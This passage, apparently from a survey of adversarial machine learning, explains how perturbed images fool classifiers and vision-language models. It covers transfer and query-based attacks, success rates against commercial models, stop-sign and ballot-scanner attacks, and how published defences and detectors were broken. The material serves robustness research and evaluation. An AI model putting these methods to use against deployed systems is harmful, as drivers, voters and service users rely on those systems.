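where Jᵢ(x′)ₜ is network i's softmax value for the target label t, and the weights αᵢ add up to one. They attacked four networks together and tested the fifth. It gave the target label for 11% (GoogLeNet) to 46% (ResNet-50) of the pictures, although the root-mean-square change had grown to about 30. For untargeted attacks the ensemble reduced the fifth network's accuracy to 6% or less, with a smaller change of about 17.

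The averaged loss does not require every network to choose the target label. If three networks give the target a value of 0.9 and the fourth gives it zero, the average is 0.675 and the loss is about 0.39, the same as if all four gave 0.675. The networks in the ensemble gave the target label for 63% to 99% of the pictures.

Liu and colleagues also sent their pictures to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose training data and labels they did not know. Of the targeted pictures made on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels irrelevant to the original and 2% received labels close to the target. The ensemble raised these rates to 76% and 18%. Clarifai labelled a photograph of rose hips with the target "stupa", a Buddhist monument, as "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". The researchers judged by eye which labels were close to the target, so the 18% is approximate.

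Momentum is a second improvement. Ordinary iterative attacks use only the latest gradient, whereas a momentum attack keeps a running total:

g ← μg + ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₁, then x′ ← x′ + α sign(g)

where μ sets how much of the old total survives. Suppose that, after scaling, the slopes for one colour value over four steps are 3, −1, 3 and −1. An ordinary attack moves the value up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. With μ = 1, the totals are 3, 2, 5 and 4, and the value rises every time. The attack follows the general trend and ignores brief reversals, which are more likely to be quirks of the surrogate.

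A third method is to resize or crop the picture at random before each gradient calculation. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the picture, so it cannot rely on an exact alignment of pixels. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which is based mainly on this idea. At each step, M-Attack crops the altered picture at random, to between half and all of its original size, and enlarges the crop. It then changes the pixels to make the crop resemble a target picture, as measured by three versions of CLIP. CLIP is a public network that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, which are similar when a picture and a caption match.

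Comparing whole pictures without cropping gave the closest match to the target on the surrogates, but the lowest success rate on commercial models. An attacker who optimises too closely for the surrogates can therefore do worse against the model under attack.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who can query the target may not need a surrogate. If the service returns a score or probability for each label, the attacker can estimate the gradient with finite differences. The slope for colour value i is approximately

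(J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

where eᵢ changes only that value and h is small. This takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for one gradient on a CIFAR-10 picture and 301,056 on a 224 by 224 photograph. Twenty steps of PGD would need 122,880 queries for the small picture and about six million for the large one.

In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues estimate gradients from class probabilities and propose ways to keep the number of queries from growing with image size. For example, an attacker who divides the pixel values into 100 groups and changes each group together needs only 200 queries to estimate a rough gradient, whatever the resolution.

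Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It picks a random square in the picture, shifts each colour channel inside it to the limit of the perturbation budget, and queries the target. It keeps the change if the correct label's lead over the others has shrunk, and otherwise undoes it. The squares get smaller as the attack proceeds. It often needs only tens or hundreds of queries on ordinary ImageNet networks, but evaluators of more robust models commonly allow it 5,000.

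### Following the boundary with labels alone

Many services return only a label, so an attacker has no slope to estimate. Label-only attacks therefore start from a picture the target already gets wrong, such as random noise or a photograph of something else, and move it towards the original.

Boundary Attack does this by trial and error. At each step it moves the picture slightly sideways in a random direction and slightly towards the original, then keeps the new picture if the label is still wrong. It wastes most of the information in each query and can take hundreds of thousands of queries to reach a small perturbation.

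HopSkipJump uses the labels more efficiently. It first finds the boundary by binary search along the line between the original and the misclassified picture, where ten queries narrow the interval by a factor of 1,024. It then submits copies of the picture at that boundary point, each with a different small random change. It adds up the changes that gave a wrong label and subtracts those that gave the correct one. The total points roughly away from the correct region, as the gradient would. The attack moves in that direction, searches again for the boundary and repeats. It typically uses between a thousand and a few tens of thousands of queries.

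| Attack | What the target returns | Typical number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a public network | Nothing before the final attempt | 0 |
| Surrogate trained on the target's labels | Labels | 800 to 6,400 on MNIST, shared by all pictures |
| Finite differences | Scores | 6,144 per gradient on CIFAR-10 |
| Square Attack | Scores | Tens to 5,000 per picture |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | Hundreds of thousands per picture |
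| HopSkipJump | Labels | 1,000 to tens of thousands per picture |

The two label-only attacks have a misclassified picture at every stage and use extra queries only to bring it closer to the original, so the number of queries they need depends heavily on how small the perturbation has to be. The owner of a service could try to detect an attack by looking for thousands of near-identical pictures from one account, although Papernot and colleagues point out that attackers could divide the queries among several users.

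### Perturbed pictures and vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer, so it has no fixed list of labels. An attacker who has the model's weights can still treat the next word as the label. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* shows this on PaliGemma 2, an open model, using a picture of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?" After 4 of 20 gradient steps, the score for "stop" was still 1.3 higher than the score for "go". By the end, "go" was 8.1 ahead. The same method could make the model answer "eject", a word a programmer might never have planned for. The demonstration used a single picture and full access to the model.

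Attacks on commercial models mostly rely on transfer. In a small test, *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) used an open model, Florence-2, to make adversarial pictures of cats, which GPT-4V identified as dogs. Li and colleagues reported success rates above 90% for M-Attack on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested two older attacks, strengthened with ensembles and random resizing. They succeeded 46% and 64% of the time on GPT-4o, 37% and 59% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 53% and 64% on GPT-5.4.

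*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tests several attacks on the same models with the same 100 pairs of pictures. The attacker alters the first picture of each pair so that the model describes the second. In one case, the model described a scene with a duck as a rusty metal object lying in water. The paper's own attack, VISTA, first covers parts of the picture with grey patches and queries a vision-language model about each version. It then concentrates the perturbation where covering the picture changed the answers most. VISTA-Proxy sends these queries to an open model, Qwen3-VL, and never queries the target. VISTA-Victim sends the target itself 121 queries per picture. Both versions compute the perturbation on eight public image encoders, with momentum and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates in per cent, including those for M-Attack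 and a related method, FOA-Attack.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96 | 81 | 9 |
| FOA-Attack | 92 | 84 | 20 |
| VISTA-Proxy | 93 | 81 | 64 |
| VISTA-Victim | 97 | 85 | 70 |

With 100 pairs, the difference between the attacks is large enough to rank them on Claude, but not on GPT-5 or Gemini. A test with M-Attack alone would have suggested that Claude was highly robust, but M-Attack's low success rate was mostly due to the weakness of the attack. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy removed the step that locates sensitive regions, VISTA-Victim's success rate on Claude fell from 70% to 19%.

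The perturbation budget matters just as much. At 8/255, VISTA-Victim succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-5 and 46% on Gemini, while no attack exceeded 5% on Claude. At 4/255, VISTA-Victim's rates were 26%, 11% and 1%. The high rates in the table are for 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so they are weak evidence about perturbations that are truly hard to see.

"Success" is also defined more loosely here than for a classifier. An attack passed if a language model scored the description of the altered picture at least 0.3 out of 1 for similarity to the description of the target picture. Human judges mostly agreed with the verdicts, accepting 77.7% of VISTA-Proxy's results compared with 79.3% for the automatic score. But at a threshold of 0.7, VISTA-Victim's success rates fell to 45%, 40% and 11%. GPT-5's descriptions contained at least one of three keywords for the target in 88% of VISTA-Proxy's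 attempts, but all three in only 19%. The attack often changes the main subject of the description without reproducing the details of the target.

Models that reason before answering were vulnerable too. VISTA-Proxy succeeded 81% of the time on OpenAI's o3, 57% on Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking. On five smaller open models, its success rate ranged from 53% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 81% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

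Failed attacks can still affect the model's answer. Li and colleagues found vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract" in 6% to 21% of GPT-4o's answers and 45% to 76% of Gemini 2.0's when they examined failures of three earlier attacks. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) prints replies from Gemini-2.5 and Claude-4.5 that mention a "painterly" texture and a "dream-like filter". Those perturbations had damaged the description but were visible to the models.

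### Weaknesses that different models share

The early MNIST tests suggested that adversarial examples are not specific to one training run. Later experiments extended that finding to ImageNet networks of different designs and to commercial models whose training data the attackers never saw.

The surrogate's design still makes some difference. Papernot and colleagues tried nine surrogate designs against one MNIST network at ε = 0.4. The surrogate with the target's design had a transfer rate of 76%, and the other eight ranged from 43% to 66%. Removing all the convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, caused the biggest drop. Papernot and colleagues call the overall effect limited, but the range seems too wide for that description. In Liu and colleagues' tests, however, similarity of design was a poor guide to transfer. Pictures made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly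 more often than pictures made on the two other ResNets did.

Vision transformers differ more from the older designs because they cut a picture into patches and process the patches together. With matched training, convolutional networks can withstand small perturbations about as well as transformers. Transformers at first seemed more robust, but in many comparisons the two had also been trained differently. Adversarial examples transfer between the two families in both directions, though simple attacks usually transfer less well across families than within one. The VISTA results don't show how much this matters for commercial models, because all eight of its surrogates were transformers and the targets' designs are secret.

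It is less clear what the models have in common. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that perturbations transfer because they line up with the weights of many models. Papernot and colleagues found that their surrogates' gradients were correlated with the target's, but they had trained those surrogates on labels produced by the target. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of independently trained ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular to each other, even though the networks' decision boundaries nearly coincided on the plane they plotted.

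An attack can transfer between two models even if their gradients are nearly perpendicular. Suppose the cosine of the angle between the gradients is 0.05, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a 224 by 224 picture typically have a cosine of about 1/388, so 0.05 would be far from chance. If the loss were linear, a step along the surrogate's gradient would raise the target's loss one-twentieth as much as an equally long step along the target's own gradient, so the attacker would have to go about twenty times as far for the same effect. That would fit the finding that large changes transferred and small ones did not.

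This arithmetic does not explain why the gradients would be related. One proposal is that models trained on similar pictures learn the same easily altered features. Transfer rates alone cannot test this idea or explain why VISTA-Victim at 8/255 succeeded so often on GPT-5 and almost never on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

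## Perturbations that work on many images and on real objects

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each picture and feed the altered pixel values directly into the model. An attacker who wants to fool a car's camera or a ballot scanner can do neither, and has to prepare one pattern in advance that works on whatever the device records.

### One perturbation for most images

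A universal perturbation is one fixed change that causes errors on most images it is added to. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a change v within a size limit, ‖v‖ ≤ ε, that alters the classifier's output, C(x + v) ≠ C(x), for a chosen share of natural images x. Unlike a trojan's trigger, a universal perturbation works on a model that nobody has tampered with.

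Their procedure builds v up from a sample of images.

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Add v to the next image. If that already changes the label, go on to the following image.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes the image across the boundary, and add it to v.
4. Project v back into the budget.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, going through the sample several times if necessary, until v changes the labels of the chosen share.

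This can only work if different images have boundaries that face similar directions. Suppose each image has two values and v may have an ℓ2 length of at most 4.5. Image A changes its label when the first value rises by 3, and image B when the second rises by 4. Changing both labels takes v = (3, 4), which has length 5 and exceeds the limit. Now suppose B's boundary is the same distance away but faces a direction closer to A's, so that B changes its label when 0.8 times the rise in the first value plus 0.6 times the rise in the second reaches 4. After the procedure handles A, v is (3, 0), which moves B more than halfway to its boundary. The procedure then adds (1.28, 0.96) to reach B's boundary, and the total has a length of about 4.4, within the limit.

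Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks, using 10,000 training images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255. On 50,000 other images, these perturbations changed between 78% (VGG-19) and 94% (VGG-F) of the networks' labels. These figures include images that the network had already mislabelled, so they are not exactly error rates. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

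The perturbations also transferred to networks other than the one they were made for, where they changed 39% to 74% of labels. The perturbation made for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on every network.

On a network called CaffeNet, random noise changed 10% of labels, while a universal perturbation of the same ℓ2 size changed 85%. To find out why, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest adversarial change for many separate images and found that most of these changes lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random combination of the 100 main directions changed 38% of labels on new images. The decision boundaries around unrelated photographs therefore tend to face similar ways, though the procedure for making universal perturbations finds a much more effective direction than a random combination does.

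### Averaging over viewpoints

A universal perturbation is still designed for an attacker who controls the exact pixel values. In the physical world, the angle, light, printer and camera change those values. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) note that printed adversarial images had still fooled classifiers when photographed with a phone held roughly straight in front of them. But they also note that standard perturbations often failed once the viewpoint varied. In their preliminary tests, universal perturbations were not inherently robust to such changes either.

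Their solution, expectation over transformation (EOT), builds the changes into the optimisation:

maximise over x′ the average, over t drawn from T, of log P(y\*|t(x′)) − λ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂

T is the range of conditions the attacker expects, and t is one random draw from it, such as "rotate by 20 degrees and darken slightly". P(y\*|t(x′)) is the model's probability for the target label under those conditions. The second term penalises visible changes, and λ sets its weight. These changes are measured in LAB, a colour scale on which equal distances look about equally different to people.

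The logarithm steers the attack towards perturbations that work under all the conditions. Suppose one perturbation gives the target label a probability of 0.99 from one viewpoint and 0.01 from another. Its average logarithm is about −2.3. A perturbation that gives 0.6 from both viewpoints averages about −0.5, so it has the higher EOT score. At each step, the attack draws a fresh set of conditions, computes the gradient through each, and uses the average gradient to update the perturbation.

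For a solid object, x is the pattern of colours on its surface, and t includes rendering the object from some angle. Athalye and colleagues allowed any rotation, lighting from half to double the normal brightness, camera noise and errors in the printer's colours. They then 3D-printed a turtle designed to make Inception v3 label it "rifle", and photographed it 100 times while walking around it and moving it. The network labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and correctly labelled it a turtle in 2. For a baseball with the target "espresso", the network gave the target label in 59 photographs, another wrong label in 31 and the correct label in 10. Unaltered prints of both objects never fooled the network.

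The attackers had Inception's weights, and they chose the viewpoints by hand. A perturbation made with EOT isn't guaranteed to work outside the range T, and a wider range generally requires a larger perturbation. Some of the altered objects look normal, while others have visible blotches.

### Patches

An adversarial patch gives up on being invisible. It is a pattern confined to one region of the picture, where the attacker may set the pixels to any values at all. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, compute one with a version of EOT that averages over backgrounds as well as viewing conditions:

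maximise over p the average, over x, t and l, of log P(y\*|A(p, x, l, t))

Here A transforms the patch p by t (a rotation or a change of size) and pastes it into the picture x at location l. Because the average covers many pictures and locations, the patch is universal, and the attacker doesn't need to know what else will be in the scene.

That makes patches well suited to physical attack. A camera easily picks up strong colours but may miss a change of a few steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The attacker only has to print a sticker and place it near the object, and can share the file with people who know nothing about optimisation. Brown and colleagues also note that many systems run without a person checking each image, so the sticker may go unnoticed.

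Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and VGG-16 labelled the image "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid a printed patch beside the banana, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. In digital tests, the patches worked much better than a picture of a real toaster of the same size. They suggest that a classifier that can give only one label has to pick the most prominent item, and that the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. If so, a patch should disrupt an object detector less, because a detector finds and labels each object separately. They expected a detector to report a toaster but still label the other objects correctly.

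The researchers made the patch using five networks, including VGG-16. The patch had some effect on a phone app whose model they had no access to, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the image.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Road signs combine most of these difficulties, since a car sees them from changing distances and angles and the attacker cannot control the background. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed an attack called RP2 for this case. It minimises

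λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + the average over i of J(θ, xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), y\*)

The xᵢ are pictures of the sign, including synthetic variations and real photographs taken under different conditions. Tᵢ moves the perturbation with the sign, so it turns when the sign turns. M is a mask that is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours the printer can't reproduce.

Eykholt and colleagues decided where to place the mask by first running the attack over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours few changes, and seeing where the changes were concentrated. They then placed the mask over those areas and ran the attack again. The best-known result is a set of black and white rectangles above and below the word "STOP" that people might mistake for graffiti.

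They tested it on two classifiers. LISA-CNN, a small network trained on 17 kinds of American sign, classified the stickered stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 combinations of distance and angle they tried, from 5 to 40 feet and up to 60 degrees. GTSRB-CNN, trained mostly on German signs, classified a similar design as "Speed Limit 80" at 12 of the 15. They also filmed the signs with a phone mounted on a car moving at up to 20 mph and tested every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of these frames on LISA-CNN and 87.5% on GTSRB-CNN.

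Eykholt and colleagues attacked two research classifiers that they had built themselves and whose weights they had. The car carried the phone, but its own systems were not involved. They also cropped each frame by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped less carefully, the success rate for the target label fell to about 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, although the networks still misclassified the sign at least 90% of the time. A real car has to find the sign in the scene first. They left that step, and attacks without the weights, to other work.

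### Signs tested on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving, and claimed this as the first success of its kind. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a wider test on four recent car models from leading brands, which they borrowed or rented. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, giving five functions to attack.

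They tested "hiding" attacks, meant to stop the car from noticing a sign, and rebuilt the three methods that had transferred between models in earlier physical tests: RP2, SIB and FTE. Because the cars' software is secret, they computed each attack on two public object detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. They tested 30 combinations in all, driving past each sign three times at 5 mph in a sunny rooftop car park.

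In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed every time. The other two, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5, each succeeded in all three runs against the same car's stop-sign function. Neither worked on that car's speed-limit function. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. FTE fooled none of these four cars, although it had the best published transfer rate (89.8%) and had reportedly fooled a commercial car.

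Wang and colleagues think one reason is a feature they call spatial memorisation. They placed a sign in view of each car for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. An attack on such a car must hide the sign at every moment when the car could detect it. If a sticker has a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments, it hides the sign throughout only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The reverse attack, which makes the car detect a sign that isn't there, needs to succeed only once. With a 10% chance at each of ten such moments, it would work about 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of published hiding attacks in this way, some fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

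But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the only car without it resisted all six attacks and the only vulnerable car had it. Many of the attacks probably also failed because they transferred poorly from the public detectors. The road tests covered only attacks that hide signs, so they don't show how the cars would respond to false ones.

### Marks on paper ballots

Reading a ballot is far simpler than reading a road, because the scanner only has to cut out a small image of each bubble and decide whether it is blank or marked. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who takes over a ballot printer and prints bubbles that look empty to voters but count as votes. They trained six classifiers, from a linear SVM with 2,001 weights to vision transformers with about 57 million, and attacked them with full access to the weights.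 Gradient masking made the usual loss useless on some of the classifiers, so they switched to a loss based on the margin between scores, much like Carlini and Wagner's.

On the digital images, perturbations of up to 16/255 reduced all six classifiers' accuracy on blank bubbles to zero. Mahmood and colleagues then printed the altered bubbles on an office laser printer, scanned them and passed them through a network trained to remove printing noise. The table gives accuracy on blank bubbles in per cent.

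| Model | No attack, printed | 8/255, digital | 8/255, printed | 16/255, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 84.8 | 0 | 22.6 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | 100 | 45.0 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-16 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-20 | 99.4 | 0 | 98.4 | 96.2 |
| Twins (transformer) | 100 | 0 | 84.2 | 84.4 |
| CaiT (transformer) | 100 | 100 | 97.4 | 13.6 |

Printing removed most of the attack's effect on four of the six models. A laser printer imitates grey with patterns of black dots, which obscure small differences in shade. Accuracy on the digital images did not reliably predict the results on paper, as ResNet-20 and CaiT show. The SVM was the weakest on paper, but it was too inaccurate on faint or partial marks to be of practical use, so CaiT is the more worrying case.

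The four better results may not hold against a stronger attack, because Mahmood and colleagues did not use the idea behind EOT. They computed the perturbations without modelling the printer, the scanner or the noise-removing network.

Even a low success rate could matter in a close election. To adapt the paper's example, suppose 12% of voters leave a race blank and the rest split 45% to 43%. The attacker alters the trailing candidate's bubble on every ballot, and the scanner misreads 10% of them. The trailing candidate gains 1.2 points from blank ballots. On the leader's ballots, a misread bubble looks like a second vote, and if 30% of those voters submit the ballot anyway, the leader loses 1.35 points. The trailing candidate wins 44.2% to 43.65%, even though the classifier has 90% robust accuracy.

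None of the six models comes from a real voting machine. Manufacturers had not yet published their methods, so Mahmood and colleagues chose common designs. An audit of the paper ballots could reveal that the count was wrong, though not necessarily why.

### From pixels to objects

The turtle, the toaster patch and the stop sign are good evidence that adversarial examples can survive printing, photography and changes of angle. In each case, though, the attackers had the weights of the model they fooled and could make fairly large changes. Attacks were much less reliable on the phone app and the commercial cars, where the attackers had neither the weights nor a close copy of the model. Even so, one stop-sign function failed in six runs out of six against two of the attacks, which shows that a product on sale can be vulnerable.

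There is much less evidence of real misuse. Researchers staged all the physical attacks described here, and Guo and colleagues present altered road signs and medical scans as potential dangers. The phishing pages that NIST describes are real, but they involved digital images, not physical objects. Criminals may also have easier options, such as putting a bag over a stop sign to hide it. A dishonest ballot printer would have more use for a subtle perturbation, because voters look at the ballot before they fill it in.

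## Measured, apparent and proven robustness

The robust accuracies given so far all come from attacks, so each one is an upper bound that a better attack might lower. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the classification. The model may also be robust on some of the other pictures, since a proof can fail because the method is too crude.

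Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly. An attack changes the model's predictions on 400 of these, and a proof shows that no allowed change to the picture can do so for 300 of the remaining 500. True robust accuracy then lies between 30% and 50%. Nobody knows whether adversarial examples exist for the other 200 pictures. A better attack might find them for some, and a tighter proof might rule them out for others, so a wide gap between the two bounds may reflect weak tools rather than anything unusual about the model.

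Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* why the gap is hard to close. Computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method stays fast as the networks grow. They add that proofs often underestimate robustness badly, especially if the model was not trained with the proof in mind, and that attacks usually give a much closer estimate. But the estimate is only close if the attack is good, and many researchers tested the defences they proposed with weak attacks.

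### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker but leaves its adversarial examples in place.

For example, suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before the image reaches the network. Values of 0.34 and 0.341 both become 0.3, so the gradient at 0.34 is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker can still change the network's input, though, because adding 8/255 to 0.34 gives 0.371, which rounds to 0.4.

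Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found three ways in which defences obfuscate gradients. Some defences use steps, such as rounding, that have no useful gradient. Others add randomness, so a gradient computed for one random draw is wrong for the next. A third group runs a long chain of computations before classifying, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control as it passes back through them.

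They also list five symptoms.

- FGSM does better than PGD. Many small steps should find at least as high a loss as one large step, so if they don't, the iterative attack is stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, as they did on the MNIST network that Papernot and colleagues trained on FGSM examples.
- Accuracy stays above zero under an unlimited budget, although the attacker could simply swap the picture for another.
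- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the budget does not raise the success rate.

A model can have masked gradients without showing all of these, so they are warning signs and not a complete test.

Masking can also arise by accident, as it did in the ballot classifiers of Mahmood and colleagues. These had no defence, yet some kept an accuracy above zero however large the perturbation, because computer arithmetic has limited precision. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is the softmax values minus the correct answer, which is 1 for the right label and 0 for the other. If the right label's score leads by 110, the other label's softmax value should be about 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the other label's value as 0 and the right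 label's as 1. Both differences are then exactly zero, and so is every gradient further back in the network.

In one test, the networks were so confident that PGD, the standard attack, failed at its first step. This happened for all 500 filled-in bubbles on a small convolutional network and for all 1,000 bubbles, filled or blank, on a ResNet-20. It never happened with the linear SVM on these pictures.

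### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued for robustness against white-box attackers without proving it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, within each paper's own threat model.

They used a different remedy for each cause. They handled rounding and similar steps by running the defence normally on the forward pass and replacing the step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If the step returns nearly the same picture it received, as a noise filter does, the attacker can skip it on the backward pass. They handled randomness by using EOT to average the gradient over many draws. They handled long chains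 of computation by searching over a different set of variables, chosen so that the gradient did not have to pass through the chain.

The table compares some of the original accuracies under attack with the results of the new attacks. The attack budget is an ℓ∞ change of at most 0.031, about 8/255, except for the filters, which the original paper tested with an ℓ2 limit.

| Defence | Data | Original accuracy, % | Accuracy under the new attack, % |
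|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 |
| PixelDefend, which "purifies" the picture first | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
| Filters such as image quilting | ImageNet | over 60 | 0 |

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. It was meant to make the network less linear, but the original tests showed a symptom of masking, since adversarial examples transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67% while the white-box attack left it at 80%. Under the stronger attack, thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training reached only 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The network had trained against a weak attack and learned to withstand only that attack.

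The paper that introduced random resizing dismissed an attack that averaged over many more random choices as "computationally impossible", but such an attack was easy to carry out with EOT.

The two defences without masked gradients were forms of adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues could not lower either defence's accuracy below what its paper claimed, though one paper claimed only modest accuracy.

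### Adaptive attacks

After 2018, researchers increasingly tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after seeing the complete defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, even though nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation.

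One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which outputs survive, so the loss jumps up and down and the slope at one point doesn't predict the slope at the next. Its inventors claimed 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when they combined it with adversarial training, relying partly on transfer attacks, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the slope over 20,000 random perturbations around the picture, which smoothed out the jumps. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16%, lower than with adversarial training alone.

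A second case involved a detector that added random noise to each picture and rejected the picture if the network's scores changed too much. Its inventors had noticed that noise changes the scores more for adversarial examples than for normal pictures, and they reported detecting 71.4% of attacks. But the standard attacks produce different kinds of adversarial examples. PGD raises the loss as far as it can, which makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong label. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just across the decision boundary, where a little noise can move the picture back across it.

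An attacker who knows what the detector measures can avoid both. Tramèr and colleagues picked a normal picture of another class and altered the original until its scores matched those of the chosen picture. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the attempts, or 10% in a version that needed more computation. When they also averaged the attack over the noise, the detector caught none.

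Complicated defences can be hard to attack without being robust. One classifier in the study combined three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a detector. It was so erratic that it misclassified even an unaltered picture in 5% to 10% of repeated submissions. An attacker could beat it by submitting the same picture until it made a mistake.

Combining weak defences does not help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of detectors, including feature squeezing, which simplifies an image and checks whether the classifier's output changes. Attacks designed for each combination defeated all of them with small perturbations, and the combinations were not much harder to defeat than their individual parts.

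All thirteen defences failed, but Tramèr and colleagues had chosen them to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often published defences fail. They did, however, report on every defence they selected, and all thirteen had passed peer review. They stress that they were testing how the defences had been evaluated, and that some of the techniques might still be useful. No single attack worked on all thirteen, so they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

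### AutoAttack and the RobustBench rules

A standard attack can catch common mistakes, even if the best attack has to be tailored. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack for this purpose. It runs four attacks in turn, each only on the pictures the earlier ones failed to break, and counts a picture as robust only if it survives all four. If one attack breaks half of the test set and another breaks the other half, the average accuracy under the two attacks is 50%, but an attacker who can use both reduces accuracy to zero.

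| Component | How it searches | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD that sets its own step size | A badly chosen step size |
| APGD with the targeted DLR loss | The same, towards nine wrong labels in turn | Gradients that vanish because the model is very confident |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary | Mistakes shared by attacks that maximise a loss within a fixed budget |
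| Square Attack | 5,000 queries with random squares | Gradients that are useless for any reason |

Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget, so its first step can cross the whole permitted range. In a 100-step run, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. The search therefore starts wide and gradually narrows to refine the best result.

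The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) deals with overconfidence. In its untargeted form it is

−(z_y − highest other score) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the correct label's score, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for truck, and a picture of a cat, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or about −0.33. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the network's labels unchanged, but the softmax value for "cat" becomes exactly 1 in computer arithmetic and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. The DLR loss is still −0.33 and still has a slope. Because it needs a third score, Mahmood and colleagues had to modify it for ballots, which have only two classes.

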